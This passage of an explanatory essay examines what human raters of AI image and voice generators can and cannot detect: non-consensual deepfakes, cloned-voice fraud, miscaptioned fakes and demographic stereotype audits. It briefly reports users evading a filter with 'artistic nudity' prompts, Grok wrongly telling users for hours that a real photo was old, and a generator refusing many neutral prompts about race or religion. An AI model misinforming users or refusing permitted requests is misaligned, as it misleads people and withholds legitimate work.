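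Private people are also the ones a name filter can't list. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over sexual images, and in one girl's case the abusers started from yearbook and homecoming photos, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. In Pennsylvania, a mother told Silverman that a classmate had used a different app to make sexualised videos of her daughter and four other girls. The daughter found out when friends came up to her at school. Her friends knew her face and knew she hadn't agreed to anything, and a hired rater a thousand miles away would have known neither. (A rater who could see that the girls were minors could object without knowing either.)

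Users can also get around filters. Baltimore cites a newspaper report of users evading the January restrictions by asking for "artistic nudity." Developers can fix that kind of failure. Pictures of clothed private people are a different problem, because the filters are working correctly when they let those pictures through.

A better rule is to refuse to undress or re-dress any real person in an uploaded photo, which is close to what X announced on January 14. Applying it doesn't require knowing who the woman is or what she agreed to, only that the picture started from a photograph of a real person. The drawback is that a swimwear model can't make her own catalogue picture, and a shop can't offer customers a virtual fitting room for swimwear. I expect many developers would accept that for bikinis. The drawback is greater for ordinary clothes and poses, where most photo editing is innocent.

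### Adverts, the dead and the boss

Much misuse of people's likenesses isn't sexual. In October 2023, Tom Hanks warned his followers about an advert for a dental plan that used an AI version of him. Real actors do appear in adverts, so a rater can't tell from the advert alone whether Hanks agreed to it. A filter that blocks celebrity likenesses helps if the developer is willing to turn away people who have a licence too.

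It isn't obvious whose consent counts when the person depicted is dead. OpenAI let users of its video generator Sora depict historical figures, but in October 2025 it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. The company acknowledged a free-speech interest in showing historical figures but said that families should ultimately have control. A rater can recognise King and see when a clip mocks him, but can't tell from a respectful clip for a school lesson whether it needs the estate's permission, because that is a legal and moral question.

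Fraud often requires impersonating someone few people know. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and then sent about $25 million to criminals. Everyone else on the call was fake. A list of celebrities would not include a finance director, so a rater judging that footage would see only an ordinary meeting.

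### Cloned voices

Speaker similarity, a standard measure of how good a voice clone is, also measures how well the clone impersonates someone. Suppose a company clones the voices of an audiobook narrator who licensed hers and a student whose voice somebody took from a birthday video to call his grandmother and ask for bail money. Listeners give both clones 4.6 out of 5 for speaker similarity. The narrator's publisher and the caller are both pleased with the score because they both want the clone to sound like the real person.

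Engineers can't fix this by aiming for a lower similarity score. A clone that scores 3 is less useful to the narrator but may still be good enough to defraud a frightened grandmother over a bad phone line. Automatic similarity scores have the same problem. They come from speaker verification, which some banks use to admit customers by voice, so training a clone to score well also trains it towards passing that sort of check. Developers who only need a pleasant voice can avoid the problem by inventing one, as with the second woman on the beach, instead of cloning a real person's.

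In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues tested whether listeners can tell that a voice is a clone. They played people 80 voices, half of them human and half generated, and asked which were which. Some of the generated voices were clones of particular people, and others had no human original. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, compared with 41% of the voices without an original and only 62% of the real voices.

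A listener who calls every voice human would be right about every real voice and wrong about every clone, so a fair measure averages the accuracy on each. These listeners were right about 62% of the real voices and 42% of the clones, for an average of 52%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) also tested how well people judge a speaker's identity. When people heard a real voice and its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was generated, they correctly identified generated voices about 60% of the time. That is higher than the 42% in the other experiment, but different recordings and cloning tools could easily account for the gap. Both studies used generators that are now old, so today's clones are probably harder to detect.

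The listeners in these experiments had been told that some voices were fake, but nobody has warned the grandmother. She knows her grandson, though, so she may notice a wrong phrase or a joke he'd never make. A paid rater doesn't know the person and lacks her reason to care.

Listeners who were better at detecting cloned voices would be harder to defraud, but they still couldn't hear whether the speaker had consented. Someone who is losing their speech to motor neurone disease can have their voice cloned while they still have it, and use the clone to talk to their family. A perfect detector would correctly flag both that voice and the fake grandson's as synthetic, but the result wouldn't show that only the first speaker had agreed to the cloning.

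## Can a rater tell how an image or clip will mislead?

Wang and colleagues asked raters about the picture of the man asleep under red paint. One rater wrote, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains." Another found the picture "scary without knowing it is paint" and expected most people to see blood. Both raters knew it was paint from the prompt, which was on the screen next to the picture. They guessed how people without the prompt would react, partly because the study asked how harmful others would find each image.

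Raters often see the prompt, but later viewers usually don't, because it stays in the app where someone typed it. They see the picture with whatever the poster writes. A rater can foresee that people will mistake paint for blood, because the paint is visible in the picture. But if someone posts the picture as a photo of a man stabbed in his sleep in Leeds last night, the rater had no way to foresee the place or the date, because the poster added them.

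### Fabrication and misleading context

Suppose someone generates an image of a flooded street. An insurer prints it in a brochure about flood cover, where readers take it for an illustration. Someone else posts the same image with the caption "Carlisle, this morning", which falsely reports a flood there.

A picture is fabricated if someone generated or altered it. Whether its context is misleading depends on how someone posts it. The flood in the brochure is fabricated but misleads nobody. Real footage can also mislead. During the war between Iran and the US and Israel in early 2026, a clip went viral as supposed footage of the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh. According to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*, it was real footage of an earlier car accident.

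In the same week, the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of him addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The pictures were real, but the voice was AI-generated. A rater could judge the accent, but whether the clip misleads depends on whether viewers know that he doesn't speak Farsi.

People who rate a generator's outputs know that every one is fabricated, but they can't yet tell whether an output will mislead anyone, because nobody has posted it.

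### A storm, a bridge and a robbery

In October 2025, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, a clip that seemed to show the eye of the storm from a plane window spread on Facebook, X and Instagram. The earliest copy that fact-checkers found was on TikTok, with a caption that began "This is not real, it is a simulation made with ai", according to Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*. The clip was honestly labelled at first and became deceptive when people shared it as real footage. A rater who judged the video alone would have had to give the TikTok post and the deceptive posts the same score.

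A picture of a wrecked Jamaican hospital got tens of thousands of shares and likes on X, and the New Zealand Herald used it in a news story before removing it, according to the Miami Herald's *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage*. A reverse image search by Full Fact flagged the picture as made with Google AI, and Google confirmed that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark. The earliest known poster's biography read "Real disasters. AI visuals". Some captions identified the building as the Black River Hospital, but satellite images showed that the real hospital has a different layout and surroundings.

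The hurricane did damage the Black River Hospital, so a rater who knew the news from Jamaica might have found the picture more believable. The fact-checkers relied on a hidden watermark, satellite images and an account's biography, none of which a rater can get by looking more closely at the picture.

The time of posting can matter as much as the place. In December 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire. It did no reported damage, but a picture then spread that appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half to inspect it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the picture disrupted 32 services. A rater who saw the picture before the earthquake would have had no reason to connect the two.

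Fact-checkers can also establish that a picture is fake without settling whether the event took place. On October 18, 2026, an account on X posted what it called a photo of a couple in their eighties whom rioters in Paris had robbed of their clothes. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) found the SynthID watermark, and OpenAI's checking tool identified the picture as made with OpenAI's software. Lead Stories couldn't confirm the story, which came from a French television journalist who said on air that he had just read it in a police message.

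If the robbery did happen, people who believed the post were mistaken about the photo but not the event, which is a smaller error than believing that a bridge had collapsed. The 2026 study *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* tries to make this distinction for 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It classes 18 of them as giving viewers an understanding that was "only narrowly inaccurate". Grading an item this way requires knowing both what was claimed and what happened.

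### How often is the picture itself fake?

Most misleading pictures and videos are still real ones with false captions, at least on X. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected about 152,000 cases from Community Notes, where X users write corrections to posts they consider misleading. They sorted the cases using keywords and an AI model given the post, picture and note.

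| | Real but miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Videos | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |

The researchers checked 600 cases by hand and agreed with the labels 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the category. A bigger problem is that the data include only posts that somebody doubted. A generated picture that fools everyone never gets a note, so the reported AI share could well be too low.

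AI-generated pictures also get more attention. They were on average 1.56 times as common among the 1% of image posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month as among all image posts. That would make them roughly a quarter of those top posts, compared with a sixth of all image posts.

Professional fact-checkers report a similar share. European fact-checkers published 1,361 articles in June 2026, and 210 of them (15%) were about AI-made or AI-altered content, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory. The share was 14% in November 2025, a record at the time. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misleading media, found that such content was extremely rare in fact-checks before 2023.

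Generators matter even though these figures suggest that a liar can do a lot with an old photo. Full Fact found that 15 of the 16 clips in one viral compilation of "Hurricane Melissa" footage were online before the storm hit Jamaica. But someone who relies on old footage has to find a clip that fits, and a reverse image search may expose it. A generator makes a new picture to match the story. One of the fakes in EDMO's report shows a Danish school class taking part in a Muslim prayer. Children praying is a harmless subject, so a rater would have no reason to flag it. The picture was useful for spreading hostility to Muslims because of the false claim that it showed a real class in Denmark.

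### Can people spot generated pictures and videos?

A false caption does less damage if viewers can see that the picture is generated. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half of each person's clips were real, and the rest were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and did about equally well on real clips (63.5%) and generated ones (61.5%). The least accurate quarter got only 45% right, though before starting they had expected to get 59%.

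Accuracy depends heavily on the material. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people correctly identified as generated 79% of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those made from text alone. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people detected 58% of generated images of everyday life and 40% of those from more specialised scenarios, while recognising about 80% of the real images in both groups. Seeing a few examples first raised detection of generated images from 42% to 56%.

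People's accuracy at telling generated still pictures from real ones ranges from near chance to quite good. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort real photos from Midjourney pictures. They got 54% right, taking about seven seconds per picture. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% on portraits. Pavão chose difficult pictures on purpose, which probably explains much of the gap. Guessing could also earn a higher score on the portrait test, because two thirds of its pool was generated and someone who answered "AI" every time would score about 67%. The 85% average is still well above that, so people can sometimes tell.

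The generators in these experiments are all at least a year old, so people probably do worse with output from the newest ones. Participants also knew, unlike people scrolling through a feed, that some of what they saw was fake.

More suspicion would not fix this. Suppose 5 of every 100 clips in a feed are generated, and a viewer is as accurate as the average participant in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. She catches 3 of the 5 generated clips but also calls about 35 of the 95 real ones fake, so about 92% of the clips she calls fake are real. An ordinary viewer would doubt fewer real clips than someone who knows that half the clips are fake, but would probably also miss more generated ones.

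Doubting real pictures also does harm. After an attack on an Iranian school killed at least 168 people, social media users accused news outlets of publishing a fake photo of the destruction. The photo was real, according to the EBU, but Grok wrongly told users for hours that it was old.

Raters never take this test in their ordinary work. They know both pictures in a pair are generated, so they can't find out whether either would have fooled them. They can only imagine being fooled, as the raters of the red paint did.

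### Why a better picture is also a better fake

Raters tend to reward the qualities that make a fake convincing. Several rating forms include questions about misshapen bodies, blurred faces and impossible-looking details. Those questions are good for building a useful generator.

People also ask much the same questions when they try to spot a fake. Athena Masson, who teaches meteorology at Jacksonville University, told the Miami Herald that viewers should check whether the text on signs makes sense and whether people move normally. She said the days of hands with too many fingers are gone. A developer who fixes the hands and signs because raters complained about them also removes two of the clues viewers rely on.

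Safety ratings can also favor realistic images. Some raters in the study by Wang and colleagues treated glitches as harm. They called distorted faces disturbing, and one read a distorted face as a sign of pain. Fixing the face would make the picture look safer to these raters and more believable as a photo of a real event.

This link is an inference from the rating forms. A direct test would have one group vote on a set of pictures while another tried to tell the generated ones from real photos. The link may be weaker than it sounds, because the pictures people like aren't always the ones they would accept as evidence. Many voters like sharp, well-composed images with rich colours, but Masson lists oversaturated colour as a warning sign. A shaky, badly lit clip would probably lose an arena vote, but it might pass more easily for a phone video of a riot.

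A fake also does not always need to be very realistic. AFP's *AI-generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* (2025) reports that the agency found dozens of fake hurricane videos, most with a visible watermark from OpenAI's Sora. The videos filled viewers' feeds despite the watermarks.

### Is this the generator's problem?

One could argue that whoever posts a picture is responsible for the harm it does. The person who made the hurricane clip labelled it, and other people passed it off as real. X took a similar view during the Iran war, when it announced that it would temporarily stop paying creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label (Copeland, *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*).

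The person who writes the false caption surely deserves most of the blame. But if the harm comes entirely from posting, a good safety rating for the picture isn't evidence that the generator is safe to release, because the rater judged the picture before anyone posted it. Developers also choose what to build and where to make it available, and those choices affect how easily people can deceive others.

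Google's experience with Google Earth shows how much the setting matters. On July 30, 2026, the company added a tool that let users zoom in on a place and generate a satellite image of it from a typed description. Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) reports that a journalist for 404 Media used it to generate an image of a blast crater in Los Angeles. Google first replied that every image contained a watermark that people could check. According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), it withdrew the tool within a day of launch, while pointing out that the generated images hadn't been visible to others in the main Google Earth view.

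A rater comparing two of those craters would have picked the one that looked more like a crater. The danger came from the satellite view, which people treat as evidence. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat calls satellite imagery a fairly "safe bet" for verifying events because it is hard to fake, in Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Months earlier, the Tehran Times had shared a fake satellite picture of heavy damage to a US naval base in Bahrain. Iranian missiles and drones had struck the base, but the picture seems to have been made from a genuine satellite image taken a year before. Copeland reports that BBC Verify noticed three parked vehicles in exactly the same spots in both images.

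Another defence is that realism is a good aim. The insurer wants its flood to look real, and a fire service wants the same of its training film. FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) criticises the tool but lists the uses Google advertised, such as drawing up real estate plans and showing Pompeii before the eruption. Google said it had seen geospatial professionals put the tool to good use.

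This defence is right. Making every picture look worse would spoil the brochure and the training film, and the watermarked hurricane videos suggest that many fakes would spread anyway. A developer can instead restrict realism where viewers are most likely to take a picture as evidence, such as in satellite views of real places. But this can also block useful pictures. When Google withdrew its tool, users lost the pictures of Pompeii as well as those of craters.

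## Which stereotypes appear only across many outputs?

When asked for "a mover helping with relocation", Alibaba's generator Qwen-Image draws a man. A rater would not object to that image, since many movers are men. But Qwen-Image also drew a man every time Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation" while building *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test of stereotyped defaults. A rater who saw only the first image could not tell that the generator has trouble drawing a mover who isn't a man.

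Researchers look for this kind of aggregate stereotyping with a distribution audit, in which they generate many outputs and measure the composition of the whole set.

### How an audit works

The auditor starts with a neutral prompt, which leaves out the attribute under study. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) used four: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestrio ran each prompt 400 times on each of two models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and kept all 3,200 images, because selecting the best or the oddest would bias the count.

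Next, somebody or something has to label the pictures. Balestrio used a program that finds the largest face in each one and guesses the person's gender, race and age. The auditor then works out each group's share and compares it with a reference, such as an even split or the census. (People can also judge whole sets by eye, as in *MineTheGap* (2025), where participants compared two sets of 15 images for bias.)

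An audit describes a generator at particular settings. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the shares can change with the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt.

The shares are also only estimates, because another run would give different pictures. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, requested 20 pictures of a programmer from an older OpenAI generator, GPT-image-1, and 80% of them showed men. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n images is

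1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 16 of 20 images (80%) show men, the margin of error is 17.5 percentage points, so the generator's true share of men could plausibly be from about 62% to 98%. The margin falls to 7.8 points with 100 images and 3.9 with 400, since halving it takes four times as many images.

A rater who sees one picture has much weaker evidence of bias than a rater who sees many. A generator that draws only men is just twice as likely to produce a picture of a man as a generator that draws men and women equally often.

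### Repeat the prompt, or write more prompts?

An auditor with a fixed budget can generate many images for a few prompts or a few images for many. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 47,040 prompts and generated eight images for each. They report that using a single image per prompt would have changed the overall scores by only 0.97%.

That is unsurprising for a plain count. With 10,000 prompts and one picture each, the margin of error on the overall share of men is under one percentage point, even though the pictures are all of different things.

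For each neutral prompt, the score in *BiasIG* measures how closely the mix of people in the images matches a reference mix, with 1 as a perfect match. Suppose a generator draws women exactly half the time and the reference is an even split. A single picture scores 0.85 because it has to be 100% male or 100% female, while eight pictures are usually close to an even split and score about 0.97 on average. So if Luo and colleagues scored each prompt separately, as their formula is written, the scores for one picture and for eight can agree so closely only if the generators draw much the same sort of person every time they get a given prompt. If they pooled the pictures across prompts first, the scores would agree simply because the samples are large.

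The same formula can give a high score to skewed output. A generator that draws only men also scores 0.85 for sex when compared with an even split of men and women. The eight generators in the study scored between 0.82 and 0.89 overall.

One image per prompt is enough for a quick check of a generator's overall skew, but not for a conclusion about a single occupation such as nursing, because one picture makes nurses either 0% or 100% female. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of the values that generated images express in different languages, also uses one image per prompt setting. Its margins of error therefore describe how results vary between scenarios, not how they would vary if someone ran the same prompt again.

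### What the audits found

In 2022, Bianchi and colleagues audited an early version of Stable Diffusion, using 100 images per prompt. A program classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US workforce. All of the generated flight attendants were women, while women were a slight majority of flight attendants in the workforce data. The researchers called this exaggeration of a real imbalance stereotype amplification.

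Balestrio's audit of the versions available in January 2026 shows that strong defaults persisted as generators got much better. Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time, and GPT drew men 70.6% of the time. Pooling the two gives 61.5% women, which looks like a mild skew because the opposite defaults partly cancel out.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
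| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Most people would use these four phrases interchangeably. An auditor who tested only "someone" would have reported that GPT favours women. The two generators gave similar results on race, and the program classed over 96% of all the people as white. It classed none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian.

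Newer versions don't reliably do better. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 77.0% of the people from version 1.5, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from 3 Medium. In the US labour statistics Gupta and Brown cite, the average share of men across these occupations is about 50%. Some individual jobs are much further off. Women are 82% of American social workers but were 22% of those generated by version 2.1. Version 3 Medium raised that to 55% but made pilots 98% male, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. All four versions are old by now, so these results may not describe today's Stable Diffusion, but they show why each release needs checking.

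Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to wording, because the typical spread between five phrasings of the same request rose from 9.6 points to 13.3. Some of that increase is probably due to chance. With 20 images per phrasing, a generator that draws men half the time regardless of wording would show a spread of about 11 points, and version 3 Medium draws nearly equal numbers of men and women for several jobs.

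*IMPLICIT-Bench* covers scenes as well as job titles. Each of its 1,831 scenes has a neutral prompt, a prompt for the stereotype and a prompt for the opposite, and Dai and colleagues generated three images for each prompt. On the neutral prompts, Qwen-Image produced the stereotype 52% of the time and the opposite 5% of the time, as judged by an AI model. These figures don't apply to prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 39% of their original 4,705 scenes in which at least one of two AI judges rated Qwen-Image as already leaning towards the stereotype.

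In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite, and it still drew the stereotype in 31% of the images for those opposite requests. Newer commercial generators have similar defaults on these scenes. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how stereotyped an image is, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2, compared with 3.4 for Qwen-Image. Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21% of the neutral prompts, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, and an audit that counts only pictures would leave out those refusals.

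A generator can also make the members of one group look too much alike. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 1,000 SDXL images for each of six racial groups and measured how similar the faces were. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards and wore traditional dress, but a rater who saw only one of these images would find nothing wrong with it.

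### How far can anyone trust the labels?

Most of these counts depend on software that guesses gender and race from a face. Luo and colleagues compared several programs with ten trained annotators on 1,000 generated images. The best off-the-shelf program got sex right every time, age 82% of the time and race 74% of the time. After further training on about 195,000 photographs of faces, it reached 95% for age and 99% for race. Gupta and Brown checked their labels less thoroughly. One of them looked at 50 images and agreed with the program on 48.

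Even so, mislabelling can't plausibly explain the largest skews. If the four versions of Stable Diffusion had drawn men and women equally often, the program would have had to mislabel about 53% of the women, and none of the men, to produce the overall figure of 76.4% men. But label errors could easily produce a gap of five points.

Race is harder to measure than gender. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that nobody can reliably read race from appearance, so they measure skin tone instead. Balestrio measured both, and got different results about how alike the generators are. The generators looked similar by race, since the program classed at least 95% of each one's people as white. But for the prompt "a person", 94% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest of six skin types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Measuring skin tone has problems too. Balestrio noticed that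 the generators often gave women blush and warm make-up, which registers as darker skin.

Auditors don't all use the same racial and ethnic categories. Luo and colleagues leave out Hispanic people because they consider their appearance too varied to label, while other audits include them. The share of white faces in one audit therefore can't be compared directly with the share in another.

### Unusually attractive people

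Most audits count gender and race, but generated faces can be skewed in any trait that varies between people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied attractiveness. They gave 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 simple prompts that combined a racial, ethnic or national term, a sex and a job, such as a Nigerian female doctor, or sometimes only two of these. No prompt mentioned looks. They compared the resulting 51,300 faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs that estimate how attractive people would find a face.

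Two of these programs were built for rating attractiveness, and both scored the faces from 24 of the 27 generators higher than the photographs. Programs trained on real photographs might score generated faces inaccurately, so Alvero and colleagues also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the faces and photographs from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. The faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

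The programs' results suggested that the gap was shrinking in newer models, but the human ratings did not. For Midjourney, the gap in human ratings grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8.

Attractiveness scores also varied by race. Averaged over all the generators and scoring programs, faces from prompts for white people scored highest, and faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people scored lowest. One program ranked Korean faces first, but all three ranked the same three groups lowest.

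Even on real photographs, the two main programs scored white people above Black people, by 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations. On generated faces, the gaps were 0.61 and 0.74. The programs' bias therefore explains only part of the gap on generated faces, unless they also raise white faces' scores more than Black faces' scores for the same polish, which this check can't rule out. Their scores also correlate only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.5 to 0.6. For both reasons, the racial ordering is less certain than the finding that generated people are unusually attractive, which the human raters confirmed directly.

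Someone who compares two pictures and picks the better-looking face would never see this as a fault. Training on such preferences may be one cause, though Alvero and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from those of changes in training data, filtering or design.

### What the pictures do to viewers

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether such faces affect how people judge real ones. They asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which allowed the researchers to adjust for strict and lenient raters. They then rated 20 more profiles. Twelve were identical for everyone and showed real people. The other eight had the same written qualifications for everyone but different faces. About a third of the participants saw ordinary photographs, a third saw the same photographs with the skin smoothed and brightened,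 and a third saw AI-generated faces. The researchers had picked the generated faces for their looks, which earlier raters had scored 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real people.

Participants who saw the generated faces put forward 72.5% of the twelve real candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% for those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. The retouched photographs had no such effect.

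If this holds up, rating the generated faces could not reveal the harm, because the people who lose out aren't shown. The generated candidates were rated slightly more hireable and trustworthy than the real people they replaced.

The effects are small, and those on hireability and interviews are only just statistically significant. The faces were far more attractive than a typical generator's output, the experiment covered one job and one sitting, and the generated and real faces differed in racial make-up. Because the retouching was mild, the experiment can't show whether the generated faces mattered because they were artificial or only because they were so attractive. The effect also didn't clearly grow as participants saw more generated faces.

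AlDahoul and colleagues had earlier tested whether generated images change people's beliefs about groups. They showed people six images of, for example, accountants, and then asked what percentage of American accountants are men. Some participants saw six men, and others saw three men and three women. Compared with a separate group of 135 people who saw no images, those who saw six men gave higher estimates, and those who saw the mixed set gave lower ones. The same happened with estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. For race, a mixed set lowered estimates of how many people in a profession are white, but six white faces didn't significantly raise them. It made no difference whether participants believed the images came from AI or an artist.

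The conditions of these experiments made it easy for the images to influence participants' answers. Participants had to note each person's gender, race or facial hair, which drew their attention to what the question was about, and then answered immediately. Somebody who sees an accountant in an advert is much less attentive.

A lower estimate isn't always less biased, although AlDahoul and colleagues treat it that way. In their mixed sets for race, one person in six was white, and seeing such a set could push someone's estimate for American journalists away from the truth as easily as towards it.

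### What should the shares be compared with?

To call a set of outputs skewed, an auditor must first decide what an unskewed set would look like. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes demographic parity, where every group appears equally often, from proportional representation, where each group's share matches real-world figures. It cites a 2023 study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

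The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. GPT-image-1 shows men in 80% of its images of programmers, which is 30 points from an even split but only 2 points from the US workforce, where 78% of programmers are men. That share is too high for someone who wants a schoolgirl to be able to picture herself as a programmer, but about right for someone who wants a realistic picture of an American office. Judging images against labour statistics makes today's segregated job market the standard, while an even split misrepresents that market.

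Comparisons with labour statistics also depend on how a job is defined. Gupta and Brown had to decide who counts as a "cleaner", since women are about 29% of American janitors but about 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average, 46%. In the models' images, 8–20% of cleaners were women. That is below all three figures, but the shortfall ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model and the figure used. Luo and colleagues also use US job figures, which they describe as practical proxies rather than universal targets.

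Outputs can also be compared with a local reference. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) prompted three generators for people with a given job, home area or surname, and compared the results with the matching US census data. They used 150 prompts with 100 images each. Of the three generators, Google's Imagen 4 Fast differed most from the census in its share of Black people on the place and surname prompts. A single national figure would not have worked for judging those prompts, because the right answer differs by county.

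Mucher and colleagues deliberately limit their audit to measurement. They argue that what counts as an unbiased generator is a normative question, and one with legal risks in the United States. The Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and a public body that required AI companies to meet demographic targets might be compelling their speech. An audit that only reports the gaps lets the institution buying the software decide what counts as unbiased.

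In Nizam and Davis's system, the user picks an even split, real-world statistics or some other target, and an auditor checks how closely the outputs match it. Making this choice visible is better than hiding it in a score, but the outputs can match the target perfectly even if the target is a bad one.

Many of the findings hold whichever reference is used. A generator that draws 1,600 people, none of whom the software classes as Black or Asian, underrepresents both groups compared with parity, the US census or the world population. If 22% of generated social workers are women, that share is below an even split and even further below the share in the real workforce. The choice of reference changes the conclusion mainly for jobs that are themselves lopsided, such as programmer or pilot.

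### Asking for diversity can overshoot

The easiest way to reach a chosen target is to add a request for diversity to the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five generators and five occupations. People rather than software labelled the images.

| Generator and occupation | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 Image, CEO | 0% | 100% |
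| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, athlete | 0% | 100% |
| Imagen 4.0, software engineer | 0% | 90% |
| Imagen 4.0, nurse | 100% | 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev, CEO | 56% | 33% |
| DALL·E 3, nurse | 30% | 29% |

Race moved in the same abrupt way. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's teachers went from all white to all Asian.

Raza and colleagues made only ten images for each combination of generator, occupation and prompt type. Even ten women out of ten is compatible with a true share as low as 74%. The drop for FLUX's CEOs could easily be chance, but the swings from 0% to 100% could not easily be. A rater who saw one of Grok-2's female CEOs would probably think the diversity prompt was working, and could not detect either the old skew or the new one from one image.

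Correcting one attribute can also skew another. Luo and colleagues found that women made up 51% of SDXL Turbo's images for "tennis player", but only 22% when the prompt specified a South Asian player. Balestrio suggests that Gemini's 93.7% share of women could come from Google over-correcting for the male bias in its training data, though an outside audit can't test that.

Instructions to avoid stereotypes may work better when they are more specific. Dai and colleagues had an AI model rewrite neutral prompts to make the images less stereotyped, then scored the images from 0 to 100 for avoiding the stereotype while still showing the requested scene. With a general instruction, the score went from 27.4 to 26.6. When the instruction named the stereotype, such as that movers are men, the score rose to 36.0. But the same AI model had rewritten the prompts and judged the images. When Dai and colleagues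 rescored a sample with a different model, the images were rated less stereotyped, but the combined score didn't clearly improve.

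## What happens when models are ranked and trained on these ratings?

Developers use the same votes to rank generators on leaderboards and to train reward models, whose scores then guide the training of new generators. If raters favour something unrelated to quality, each of these steps can pass that preference on. Researchers have traced one such preference, for good-looking faces, through most of these steps.

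### From raters to leaderboards

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people each complete 20 rounds of ranking four faces. Participants believed a generator had made every face, but half were real photographs. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked, from 0 to 100.

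Comparing the two real photographs in each round is useful because neither has flaws left by a generator, so someone judging fidelity has little reason to favour the better-looking person. Participants did so anyway. If attractiveness made no difference to the rankings, a pattern this strong would appear fewer than 2 times in 1,000, whichever question they answered.

The bias was weaker among people who ranked by fidelity. Participants who spent longer on the survey also tended to show less bias, but this trend was not statistically significant. It is the most relevant finding for quick ratings, and a sample of 47 people is too small to show whether it is real.

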